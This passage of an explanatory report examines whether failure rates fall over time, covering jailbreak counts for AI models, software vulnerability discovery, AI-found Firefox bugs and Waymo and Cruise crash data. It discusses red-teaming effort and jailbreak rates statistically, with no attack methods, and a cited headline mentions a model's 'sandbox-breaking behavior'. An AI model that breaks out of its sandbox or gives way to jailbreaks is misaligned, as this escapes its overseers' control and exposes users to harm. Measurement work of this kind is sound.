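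If the delays are known, the analyst can divide each month's count by the share of reports that should have arrived by now. That gives 32/0.8 = 40 for month five and 20/0.5 = 40 for month six. The estimate for month six is less certain because it is based on only 20 reports. Its standard error is about 22%, compared with 16% if all 40 had arrived. The correction also works only if delays stay the same. If a developer starts paying for reports in month five, people will probably send them in sooner, and dividing by the old shares would overstate the recent rate.

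A cruder method is to follow every version for the same length of time. Ozment and Schechter counted the flaws people reported within four years of each OpenBSD release and left newer releases out of that comparison. This method doesn't require estimating the delays, but it can't be used on recent versions, which are usually the ones people care about.

### Versions that nobody has broken yet

Right censoring affects the time to a first failure. Suppose a researcher follows eight model versions for 12 weeks after release. Attackers break four of them, in weeks 1, 2, 4 and 9. Developers withdraw two unbroken versions in weeks 3 and 6, and the last two are still unbroken at the end.

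Leaving out the four unbroken versions would suggest that every version fails within nine weeks. Counting all four as survivors gives 50% unbroken at week 12, but treats the two withdrawn versions as surviving weeks when nobody could attack them. The Kaplan–Meier estimate includes each version only for the time it was under observation. At each failure, it multiplies the estimated share still unbroken by the fraction of versions then under observation that did not fail.

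| Week | Versions under observation | Broken that week | Estimated share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

With so few versions, the final estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line if the hazard is constant, but starts steep and then flattens if there is infant mortality.

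The method assumes that withdrawn versions were no more likely to fail than the rest. A developer that withdraws a version because it has heard of a weakness breaks this assumption and makes the estimate too optimistic.

Here too, time can be measured in attack strategies tried instead of weeks. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) estimates the probability that an AI agent is still unbroken after an attacker has tried a given number of strategies. It also measures the area under the opposite curve, which shows the share of jailbreaks found so far. This area is larger when jailbreaks come early, so it distinguishes an agent that gave way at the first strategy from one that gave way only at the last, even if both end up with the same share of successful attacks.

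### Testing for a jump at a new version

Suppose version A of a model fails 12 times in its first month, 6 in its second and 3 in its third. Version B then replaces it and also fails 12, 6 and 3 times. Both versions get the same amount of use every month. Each version has a clear infant mortality curve, and monthly failures rise fourfold when B replaces A.

Pooling the six months gives U = −1.60, which is not significant. Comparing the two versions' totals doesn't help, because both are 21. Kvaløy and Lindqvist describe a combined Laplace test that gives each system its own base rate and its own midpoint. If each version counts as a system, U is −3.21, so the decline within versions is clear.

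The analyst can test for the jump itself by comparing month three with month four. If the rate had not changed, each of the 15 failures would have been equally likely to fall in either month, and the chance of 12 or more in month four would be 1.8%, or 3.5% allowing for a change in either direction. When exposure differs, the expected split is proportional to it. With three times as many search hours before the change as after, three quarters of the failures should come before it if the rate is the same.

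NIST describes a more general method, the likelihood-ratio test. The analyst fits the data once with a single shared rate and once with separate rates, then calculates the maximum probability of the data under each, L₀ and L₁. If −2 ln(L₀/L₁) is above 3.84, a shared rate is implausible at the 95% level. Here it is 5.8. The test can also include a trend, which matters because version A's failures were halving every month. On that trend, month four would have had 1.5 failures, so failures jumped to eight times the trend. Clustering also weakens this evidence. With a dispersion of 2, the statistic would fall from 5.8 to 2.9, below the threshold.

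Versions can also overlap. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna while the July versions, with the same names, stayed in use in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Anyone who logs only the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" cannot separate the old version's failures from the new one's. If the new version fails three times as often as the old one but handles 10% of the work, the pooled failure rate rises by only 20%.

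Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is a good candidate for a jump test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Checking Anthropic's view against jailbreak reports would require knowing how many hours people spent searching for jailbreaks before and after the change.

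Running the same attacks on both versions of a system holds the attackers' effort constant. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. The old attacks are a constant test, but the developer has had the most time to train against them. The new rounds are more realistic, but their results aren't directly comparable with the previous model's if the attackers have improved since then.

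### What developers record and publish

| Correction | Records it needs |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Search hours or attempts for each week, by type of searcher |
| Clustering | The date of each find and the trick it relies on |
| Reporting delay | The date of discovery and the date of the report |
| Right censoring | When each version entered and left service, including versions nobody broke |
| Jump at a version change | The exact version behind each failure, and exposure for each version |

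Developers do publish how much a system was attacked in some organized tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, to estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking a set of Anthropic's filters. The 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so even careful accounting can leave the amount of attack uncertain by a factor of about two.

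SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5, which paid outsiders for finding flaws, involved about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, or one per 500 hours. With only two events, the 95% range is from one per 140 hours to one per 4,100 hours. OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips.

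These figures are totals, which are enough to calculate an average rate, but a trend test requires the number of hours searchers had spent by the time of each discovery. The figures also exclude people who attack a model in private, whose hours developers cannot log. Public incident databases generally have no exposure data.

Version records are patchier. The dated changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists a change to some safeguards two days after release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned to service three weeks later with a new filter that blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. It was still called Fable 5, and Anthropic has warned that its filters may change again. Around the same time, Anthropic opened a program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks,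 so a rise in reports that summer could be due to the program as much as to the model.

Published test scores have a similar problem. In its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gives scores for the latest versions of older models, and notes that these may differ slightly from the scores at launch. It also runs the tests without the system-level safeguards used in deployment. The scores can show whether the underlying model has changed, but users and attackers encounter the model and its safeguards together.

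## Does ordinary software become safer with age?

Ordinary software usually fails less often as it ages, but people don't necessarily find fewer vulnerabilities in it, which are faults that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner doesn't want. Software is the best long-run comparison available for AI models because copies of a program are identical, like copies of a model, and software has decades of public records.

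Everyday bugs follow the infant mortality pattern. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) cites studies in which people find bugs fastest right after release and more slowly later. The oldest, in Brooks's classic book on software projects, *The Mythical Man-Month*, uses data from the 1960s. Brooks's curve slowly rises again after its low point.

Vulnerabilities are harder to find by accident than ordinary bugs. Rescorla points out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that an ordinary bug often causes a visible failure in normal use, while a vulnerability usually has no effect until somebody sends the program an input that normal users wouldn't. People have to look for vulnerabilities, so the discovery rate depends on their effort and skill, as it does for jailbreaks.

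### Rescorla and the OpenBSD study

Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities was worth the effort. Announcing a vulnerability shows attackers how to break into every machine whose owner is slow to install the fix. That risk is justified only if an attacker would probably have found the same vulnerability anyway. If searchers were leaving fewer vulnerabilities to find, the discovery rate should fall.

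Rescorla took four operating systems from a public vulnerability database and counted the vulnerabilities discovered in each quarter after release. The totals were 111 for Windows NT 4.0, 106 for Solaris 2.5.1, 39 for FreeBSD 4.0 and 51 for RedHat Linux 7.0. Neither a linear fit nor a Goel–Okumoto curve showed a significant trend in any of them. The Laplace test indicated a decline only at the very end of each record, where Rescorla didn't trust it because of the vulnerabilities nobody had found yet. Ozment and Schechter instead summarize the result as no decline in three of the four systems and a decline in RedHat 6.2 that might have other causes.

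The lack of a significant trend is weak evidence when the counts are this small. For RedHat 7.0, the best-fitting line falls from about 8 vulnerabilities a quarter to about 1.5 over 11 quarters. Even a drop this large could be due to chance, since a constant rate would produce a slope at least as steep about 17% of the time.

Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They followed 15 versions from May 1998 to November 2005 and used the history of the source code to trace each of 140 vulnerabilities back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period.

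Discoveries of those 87 older vulnerabilities slowed, from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The decline became statistically significant on the Laplace test by the end of the sixth year. Of seven growth models, only Musa–Okumoto, in which each repair removes the same percentage of the failure rate, fitted well enough. Under that model, the discovery rate fell from 0.051 a day (one vulnerability every 20 days) at the start to 0.024 a day (one every 42 days) at the end.

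This is a very slow kind of infant mortality. The median lifetime of the older vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, and the true figure is probably higher because some were still undiscovered when the study ended. If the rate stayed on the fitted curve, it would take about another 14 years to halve again. Ozment and Schechter estimate that searchers had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities, but this estimate should be treated with caution because a Musa–Okumoto curve has no final total from which to calculate a percentage.

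### Old code improves while new code arrives

The decline in OpenBSD appears only when old code is separated from new. The table gives the totals of Ozment and Schechter's counts for the first seven and last seven release periods, omitting the middle one.

| Vulnerabilities | First seven periods | Last seven periods |
|---|---|---|
| In code from before the study | 55 | 29 |
| In code added during the study | 18 | 31 |
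| All | 73 | 60 |

If the rate were constant, a gap as wide as 73 to 60 would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so counting every OpenBSD vulnerability would have given little reason to see an improvement. A gap as wide as 55 to 29 would occur less than 1% of the time. The original code was yielding fewer vulnerabilities, but the developers kept adding code that contained new ones. The second row was bound to rise somewhat, since the study began with no new code and ended with new or altered lines making up 39% of the system.

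This resembles a series of small resets whose size is hard to predict. Version 2.4 added or altered about 420,000 lines of code and introduced 14 vulnerabilities, while version 2.9 changed 2.2 million lines and introduced 4. Renamed files inflate the line count for version 2.9, and the new security software in version 2.4 may have attracted more people looking for vulnerabilities. Across the versions old enough to compare, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of new code and the number of vulnerabilities in it.

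Rescorla's analysis also followed fixed releases, so new code doesn't explain why it found no decline. Gaps in the database don't explain it either, because the database sometimes omitted older versions from the list of affected software, which would make an old release look safer over time. Small samples are a reasonable explanation for FreeBSD and RedHat but a poor one for Windows NT 4.0, which had more vulnerabilities than the original OpenBSD code over almost as long a period. Its fitted line also rose slightly. Rescorla suggests that systems may seem to get worse at first because more people install them, so more people look for vulnerabilities in them.

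### Longer records still disagree

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. For each release, they calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines of new code, inherited code and the whole program. The rates for inherited code and the whole program generally fell in both products, while the rate for new code showed no clear trend. Both products seem to have become safer because people repaired the old code, and there was no sign that programmers had learned to write safer code.

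The size of the improvement is uncertain, because people have had far less time to find vulnerabilities in a release from 2019 than in one from 2011. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities lasted more than 477 days before a fix, and a tenth lasted more than seven years. The median for Firefox was 308 days. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the latest releases may be worse than they look.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, gives the opposite result. In *M-STAR*, Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018) counted the vulnerabilities affecting a single stable release, Debian 7, from May 2013 to November 2017, and found that the quarterly number rose. For about a year of that period, the count may include some vulnerabilities that affected only the next release, but the rise continued afterward.

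Before version 7 of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, came out, people were finding about 4 vulnerabilities a quarter in version 5 (there was no public version 6). Afterward, the rate for version 5 rose to about 10. The new release probably prompted people to search, and most of what they found was old, since 78 of the 93 vulnerabilities reported in version 7 over nearly two years also affected version 5. The Java package OpenJDK had no such jump, with 11.3 vulnerabilities a quarter before its new version and 10.6 after.

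None of these studies measured how hard people searched. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) get closer by examining how often people independently report a vulnerability that someone else has already found. This should happen less often when vulnerabilities are harder to find. They compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which are mostly for testers.

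| | External reporters | Found again | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.6% | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.3% | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.3% | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.4% | 103 |

In Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, stable releases had more than six times as many reporters as pre-release versions, and there was nearly seven times as long for someone to rediscover the same vulnerability. Yet the rate of rediscovery was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that vulnerabilities are probably harder to find in stable releases. The number of reporters is a crude measure of effort, but this is some evidence that testing and repair are effective even when the number of reports stays high.

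### A quiet period after release

Clark and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, browsers and server programs. They found that the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability tended to be longer than the time from the first to the second. If attackers found the easy vulnerabilities first, the first should turn up soon after release and later ones should take longer.

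The first interval was longer than the second in 431 releases, or 62%, and the median ratio of first to second was 1.54. For major releases the ratio was 1.8. At a constant discovery rate, the two intervals would follow the same distribution, so the first would be longer in 50% of releases and the median ratio would be 1. The median time to the first vulnerability, a period called the honeymoon, was 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years.

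The two main figures roughly agree. Suppose the discovery rate after the first vulnerability is k times the rate before it. The first interval is then longer than the second with probability k/(1 + k), and the median ratio of the two is k. The first interval was longer in 62% of cases, which gives a k of about 1.6, close to the measured median ratio of 1.54. So the discovery rate seems to rise by about half after the first find, whereas under infant mortality it would be falling at that age. Fixing the first vulnerability should offset little of this rise. If a program has 40 equally hard to find vulnerabilities and the developer fixes the first, that alone should make k 39/40, and the first interval should be longer 49.4% of the time.

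Clark and colleagues argue that the honeymoon exists because attackers need time to learn how a product works. Finding the first vulnerability may then make the next one easier to find, by revealing a type of mistake, leaving the finder with useful tools, or attracting other attackers. Reused code shortens the honeymoon because attackers already know it. In 77% of releases, the first vulnerability also affected an earlier version, so it can hardly have been easy to find. The ratio of the time before the first vulnerability to the time between the first and second was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was new in that release as when it came from older code.

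Windows XP is a good example of what familiarity can do. According to Clark and colleagues, it had 28 reported vulnerabilities in its first year, but 119 in the year after its successor Vista came out, when XP was about six years old. Vista had 66 in that same year. Microsoft presented this as a success for its new security process, but by first-year counts XP had done better. (The number of people searching had probably grown as well, so the comparison is unfair to Vista.)

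The size of the honeymoon effect is open to doubt because the 700 releases are far from independent. One old vulnerability can affect many versions of the same product. If the releases were equivalent to only 70 independent cases, a result of 62% would have borderline statistical significance.

Bursts of discovery could also produce a honeymoon without any learning. Suppose that every six months, whatever the product's age, researchers publish two vulnerabilities a week apart. A new version released on a random date will wait about three months on average for the first, then almost always one more week for the second. The difference between new and inherited vulnerabilities is better evidence for familiarity, because bursts alone wouldn't obviously cause it.

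About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities in Clark and colleagues' data were already public when the new version came out, and the developer had shipped it without a fix. Including them reduces the median wait to 83 days and the ratio to 1.0, which is what a constant rate would give. A customer deciding whether to install a new version therefore can't rely on a honeymoon. But these figures don't show infant mortality either, so waiting a few months for attackers to use up the easy vulnerabilities wouldn't have helped.

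### AI searchers in old code

In 2026, AI models helped people find vulnerabilities in existing software faster. The clearest record comes from Firefox, which received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had tried older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Over two weeks in February 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from its testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Claude's findings led to fixes for more than 100 bugs, 22 of them security flaws. Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model looks for a bug in a given file and writes a test case to prove the bug is real. It later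 switched the system to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

The 423 fixes in April break down like this:

- Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150.
- Outsiders reported 41.
- Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third came from Mythos Preview but went into other releases, a third from other models, and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

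By these figures, AI models in Mozilla's system found about 345 of the 423, or 82%. The remaining 78 or so would still have set a monthly record in 2025, so people were also searching harder by other means.

One of the bugs had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20, and fuzzers had missed yet another for years. Mozilla doesn't give ages for the rest, so it isn't clear how many were in recently written code. It rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, based on the kind of crash they caused. It usually didn't build working attacks, and most of the bugs would need to be combined with others to take over a computer. None received its top rating, which it reserves for vulnerabilities that are already public or that attackers are known to be using.

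The increase goes well beyond Firefox. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 39,638 entries in CVE, the main public list of software vulnerabilities, from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Entries that credit an AI system rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That is under 3% of the 2026 total, but most entries don't name any tool, so the real share could be much larger.

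Old code contributed to the rise in bug reports. Where the age of a bug is known, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase follows the general rise in reports, and outside the Linux kernel only 2 to 3% of entries have a known age. Lbath and colleagues found no sign that the supply of undiscovered bugs was running out, and Mozilla says it hasn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

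### When the searchers improve and the code doesn't change

A 20-year-old software bug has been there since the code was written, but the chance of somebody finding it can change. When that chance rises, as it did with Firefox, a chart of failures by age shows a jump that looks like the right-hand side of the bathtub curve, where old parts wear out.

Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and searchers have a 2% chance of finding each one in a given month. They find 20 in the first month. If the developer fixes everything they find, 616 vulnerabilities remain after two years and the monthly count is down to 12. A better tool then raises the chance to 20%. The count jumps to 123 the next month, and the program begins its fastest improvement because the developer fixes all 123. After a year with the tool, 42 vulnerabilities remain and the monthly count is about 8.

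A new tool may also find vulnerabilities that the old methods could not. If the program had another 2,000 of those, monthly reports would jump to 523. After a year there would still be 36 a month, three times as many as before the tool, even though the number of vulnerabilities remaining would have fallen from 2,616 to 180. A program can therefore have more monthly reports than before despite being much safer.

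This is a problem for any forecast based on a growth curve, because the curve describes only the vulnerabilities that current searchers can find. Even if the OpenBSD estimate of 67.6% was right for the methods people used from 1998 to 2005, it is little help in predicting how many vulnerabilities an AI model would find in the same code today.

Users' safety also depends on who searches for bugs first and whether anyone fixes them. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that attackers benefit when people can find bugs that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expert work on a single bug. On this view, defenders gain as machines become able to find everything that people can. Mozilla kept up with the repairs partly because more than 100 people contributed code. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers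 elsewhere had fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that outside programs sent them in bulk, and more people now know about any vulnerability left unfixed.

So far the extra discoveries haven't led to noticeably faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues looked at vulnerabilities that appeared in the US government's list of known attacks within 90 days of their CVE entry. The median gap between the CVE entry and the listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The researchers can't tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers have yet to use AI at scale.

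As with jailbreak tests, a developer can hold search effort constant, here by running the same model with the same budget on successive versions of a program. Failed searches are also informative, as when Mozilla's logs showed AI models trying many times, without success, to use a family of attacks that an earlier change to Firefox's design had blocked as a whole, instead of by fixing flaws one at a time.

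## Do driverless cars fail less per mile over time?

Driverless cars have probably become more reliable per mile, but the clearest improvement came during road tests with a human at the wheel. By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had injury crashes at less than a fifth of the rate of human drivers, and the taxis' rate seems to have fallen slowly.

California's road-test records give each car's monthly mileage as well as every disengagement, so they include the exposure figures that the software studies lacked. A disengagement happens when the car leaves self-driving mode, either because the system asks the driver to take over or because the driver decides it would be unsafe to continue. The driver may have prevented a crash or may just have been cautious, and a car can crash without leaving self-driving mode. Companies report collisions separately, within 10 days.

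### Two years of road tests

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied four companies that tested heavily between December 2017 and November 2019: Waymo (formerly Google's self-driving project), Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. In their model, the number of disengagements to expect from car i on day t depends on how far it drives:

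λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the car's mileage that day in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles, which is the same for all of a company's cars. At a rate of 0.1, a car that drives 50 miles a day has a disengagement about every 200 days.

Hong and colleagues tried three growth curves for λ₀: Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz (in which the rate can rise before it falls), and a Weibull curve with a limit on total failures. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that assumes very little about the shape. Of the three growth curves, Gompertz fit Waymo and Cruise best, and Weibull fit Pony AI best. Musa–Okumoto fit Zoox best, but its fitted rate was constant, at about 0.6 per thousand miles.

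The other three companies improved. Waymo's fitted rate fell from near 0.1 to about 0.05, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1. Pony AI's starting figure is uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that each drove about 10 miles a day.

The researchers also tested whether some cars were worse than others and found almost no variation among cars from the same company. This fits the idea that an AI system has no weak copies to weed out. The test is weak, though, because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise's averaged about half of one.

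### Adjusting for mileage and clusters

Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same 479 disengagements in 2026, using monthly totals and a steady percentage change in the rate per mile.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly factor | 95% range | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 0.979 | 0.95–1.01 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 0.930 | 0.91–0.95 | 1.09 |
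| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 0.864 | 0.80–0.94 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.008 | 0.96–1.05 | 1.12 |

Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, or about 80% over the two years. Zoox shows no trend, but it drove so little that the uncertainty range for its rate still includes a fall of more than half.

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times Waymo's. The decline in Waymo's rate was 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is nearly significant. Because the disengagements were clustered, adjusting for dispersion reduced this to 1.3. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress.

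The shape of the curve probably explains most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the earlier finding that Waymo's rate halved. The parameters Hong and colleagues published for Waymo imply that the rate rose from about 0.075 to 0.094 over the first eight months and then fell to 0.056. A model that allows only a steady percentage change averages the rise and the fall, so the estimated trend is small.

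### What Cruise's falling rate could not predict

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

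This may not be a failure of the method, even though Cruise had the most precisely measured improvement of the four companies. The data had ended almost four years earlier, and the disengagement rate doesn't measure how serious a fault is. With a test driver on board, the same fault would probably have added one disengagement, counted the same as a driver taking over because the car hesitated at a junction. Pan and colleagues also point out that disengagement counts miss dangerous behavior when the driver doesn't step in.

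Testing is likely to miss rare faults. Cruise's cars drove 1.28 million miles in the two years covered by the data. A situation that arises on average once in 5 million miles has a 77% chance of never arising in a test of that length.

A falling disengagement rate is reasonable evidence that drivers on similar roads will have to take over less often next month. It is much weaker evidence of how the car behaves after a collision, or when nobody is there to take over. The rate can also fall because a company picks easier routes or its drivers tolerate more before taking over.

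### Waymo's crashes per million miles

Cars without a driver have no disengagements of this kind, so crashes become the main measure. Waymo is the only robotaxi service with a long public record. Collision Repair Mag reports that no other company had published enough mileage when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared robotaxis with human drivers.

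The early crash counts are too small to show a trend. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), most of them at Waymo, found three injury crashes in 7.14 million miles, or 0.41 per million. By June 2024, Waymo (2024) had driven 22 million miles with 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* estimates that human drivers would have had 63 injury crashes over 21.2 million of those miles. A 73% reduction leaves Waymo with about 17, or 0.8 per million. The rate appears to have doubled, but even if it had been constant, there would be about a 12% chance that three or fewer of the 17 crashes fell in the first 7.14 million miles.

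In October 2024 Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity mentioned in its crash reports. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), eight more crashes then counted as injury crashes. Adding them to the 17 gives an early rate of roughly 1.1 per million miles. Under the same definition, the rate from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 was about 0.65, a fall of around 40%. Comparing the original 0.8 with the 0.71 that Waymo later published for all its miles to December 2025 would show hardly any improvement.

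Waymo publishes only running totals, which respond slowly to recent changes. Subtracting each release from the next gives the rates for 2026.

| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes per million | Airbag crashes per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The second row also includes earlier miles in Atlanta, which Waymo left out of its totals until March. The last quarter had 27 injury crashes, compared with about 36 expected at the previous rate. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Crashes in which an airbag opened also show no decline, so the improvement in 2026 is uncertain.

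There may also be a limit to how far Waymo's engineers can reduce its crash rate. By June 2026, Waymo had recorded 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against 404 for human drivers over the same distance. But it had 88 front-to-rear crashes against 169, almost half of its total of 183. According to Smart Cities Dive, the IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles rear-ended them only 40% less often. Many of the remaining crashes are therefore probably other drivers hitting a Waymo, which software updates can only partly prevent.

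### New cities, freeways and car models

A company's overall crash rate can rise when it expands into a harder city, even if its cars are improving everywhere. Waymo's injury crash rate is highest in Los Angeles, which accounted for 22% of the company's miles up to the end of 2025 and 29% of the miles it added in the first half of 2026.

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
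|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The rate fell in all four cities, but no single city's drop is statistically significant. Austin's second figure is based on only four crashes.

Atlanta is the newest city in the record. Waymo reported 0.93 injury crashes per million miles there by March 2026 and 0.81 three months later. The March figure is based on five crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.2. Although it is above the company average, it is only weak evidence that the crash rate rises again when the cars enter a new city. Human drivers in the parts of Atlanta where Waymo operates have about 6.4 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.5 in Los Angeles, so a somewhat higher Waymo rate in Atlanta wouldn't necessarily mean that the cars drive worse in an unfamiliar city.

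Waymo drove too few miles in Austin to show whether its crash rate starts high after release. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes there was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in the city during the study. At the average human rate across the four cities studied, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result by around half.

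Freeways are still an open question. The IIHS study excluded them because Waymo wasn't using them at the time, and Waymo's own comparisons cover only surface streets, since its freeway mileage is still limited.

New vehicle generations and software releases are harder to assess because Waymo pools their data. Waymo says smaller groups would make the estimates less precise. That was a good reason at 7 million miles, when there were only three injury crashes to divide. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and should expect about 35 injury crashes over that distance. A version that ran for a whole quarter and raised the rate by half would cause about 52, enough to notice. Outsiders would need each version's mileage to check for such an increase, but Waymo's public files divide mileage by location instead.

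### Recalls

Software recalls show some of the faults behind these rates. Waymo filed at least four between February 2024 and December 2025:

- In February 2024 it recalled 444 cars, after two of them hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed at an odd angle.
- In June 2024 it recalled 672, after a car hit a utility pole.
- In May 2025 it recalled 1,212, because of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.
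- In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000, because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Later recalls covered more cars because the fleet had grown and each fault was in software that the cars shared. Recalls became rarer per mile, with two in the first 22 million miles and two in the next 149 million. This is consistent with reliability growth, but four recalls are a very small sample, and a recall's date depends on when the company and regulators act. Waymo, for example, updated its software for gates and chains months before it filed the related recall.

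The school bus case also shows that a repair may not work the first time. Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. These violations would not show up in the injury crash rate, since the cars didn't hit anybody.

Smaller fleets have recalls too. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas, but without a comparable mileage record, we can't tell whether its failure rate is rising or falling.

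### Waymo's critics

In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) accept that driverless cars crash less than people do, but argue that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. Responding to a related worry about cars that stop unexpectedly in the road, Waymo says its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits the stopped car. The crash rate still leaves out failures without a collision, such as a car blocking a junction for ten minutes.

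Another objection is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so they have fewer people on board to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags open whether or not the car has passengers. Its rates of airbag crashes and injury crashes are both 82% below the human benchmark, which makes this reply fairly convincing.

The IIHS study, an outside check on the level of risk, found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. In San Francisco the rate was 35% lower, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Waymo argues that California's police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers, which would make human drivers look safer than they are and may explain part of the difference. The published rates combine all four years, so they can't show whether Waymo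 improved.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports IIHS's complaint that the patchwork of US data rules makes crash rates hard to compare. The rules also changed in June 2025, when federal regulators stopped requiring companies to report some crashes with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage. A chart of all reported robotaxi crashes per mile would therefore tend to drop that summer even if the cars had stayed the same. The change didn't affect reporting of injury and airbag crashes, so they are more reliable for following a trend.

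## Are AI medical devices recalled mostly in their first year?

Slightly fewer than half of the recalls of AI medical devices happen in the first year, but a device's chance of a first recall seems to be highest then. Most of these devices are programs that analyze scans or other test results, and the rest are machines, such as scanners, with AI in their software. They are hundreds of different products from many companies, so some can be worse than others from the start.

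### What a recall date measures

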